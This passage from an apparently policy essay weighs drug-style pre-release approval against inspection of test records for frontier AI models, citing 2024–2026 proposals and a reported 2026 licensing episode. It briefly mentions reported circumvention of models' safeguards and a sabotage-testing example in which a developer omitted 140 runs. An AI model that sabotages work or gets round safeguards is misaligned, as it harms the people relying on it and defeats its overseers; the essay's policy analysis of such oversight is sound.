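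Others were more cautious. Carpenter and Ezell concluded that the conditions for effective approval might not yet exist, but might develop through lighter rules and better tests. *Certified Safe* (2024) favoured seriously considering approval, but it too recommended preparatory steps before a regulator applied it to frontier models. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) drew lessons from the agency without treating it as a road map, and described any enforcement before release as a distant prospect.

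Two years later the US government stopped two models, although it had no approval system. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both down for everyone, and restored public access to Fable 5 on 30 June. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, but that it was unclear whether any third party had confirmed this. He wants a review agency, established by law, that could examine such claims and choose a proportionate remedy. The case suggests that a government can be able to block a product without having a reliable way to check the evidence.

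That June, President Trump also ordered officials to design a system for developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), AI policy consultant De Mooy accepts the principle but objects to the White House's plan to keep the framework secret. She suggests publishing the thresholds that trigger a review while keeping the test methods classified. Access to a model lets officials run their own tests, but it doesn't by itself let them see the developer's discarded runs.

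Industry leaders have moved towards some form of review. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that in July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body under government oversight. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, but might later have to pass the body's tests to sell in the United States. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. They disagree mainly about who should hold that power. A body funded by the companies it judges has a conflict of interest, even if most of its board is independent.

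In October the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called for AI to go through an approval process like the one for drugs. He said that convincing the FDA takes about $1 billion worth of work and that a similar process was "the very least we should have for AI", according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*. An analyst quoted in Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟* replied that a drug takes ten years to reach patients, while an AI model is out of date in six months. He feared that start-ups could not afford the process and that approved models would lose to models from countries with looser rules. He preferred compulsory insurance and direct liability for harm.

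His objection is strong against copying the drug timetable but weaker against Hassabis's proposed 30-day review, which exempts start-ups. The insurance alternative would still require checking records, because insurers would need trustworthy test results to set a price. On foreign competition, Carpenter and Ezell note that European drug regulators once accepted summaries where the FDA wanted fuller data, and later moved towards the American standard. AI may not follow that pattern, because a developer abroad can publish a model's weights for anyone to download. TechCentral points out that Hassabis's plan does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers take part.

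### Inspection without approval

A government could require developers to keep their test records and show them to inspectors, even if it did not approve each model. The AI Now Institute's *FDA for AI* (2024), a memo from a meeting of experts, argued that better record-keeping would make companies examine their own conduct and give authorities legal grounds to act after harm occurs. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing independent examiners inside AI companies, as the government does at large banks and nuclear plants, with penalties for companies that hide known risks.

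Such a system would need its own sanctions for acts such as refusing access, destroying records or publishing a false figure. With these, inspectors could find the 140 missing runs in the sabotage example and make the developer correct its card. Customers, insurers and courts could then use the corrected figure. The government would not have to decide how much sabotage is acceptable, which is the question current tests are least useful for answering.

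Without an approval requirement, however, inspectors would lose much of their power to get answers quickly. A drug company can't sell a new drug until it is approved, so it has a strong reason to send missing data promptly. That pressure weakens once the drug is on the market. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI developer that had already released its model could likewise take months to explain a gap in its registry.

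Uncertainty would also favour the AI developer. If a drug applicant's records are too poor to show whether a study is sound, the FDA can withhold approval. If an AI developer's records were equally poor, inspectors might be unable to prove that any published figure was false, and customers would keep using the model. A law could bar release until the developer had answered the inspectors' questions, but that would be a limited form of approval.
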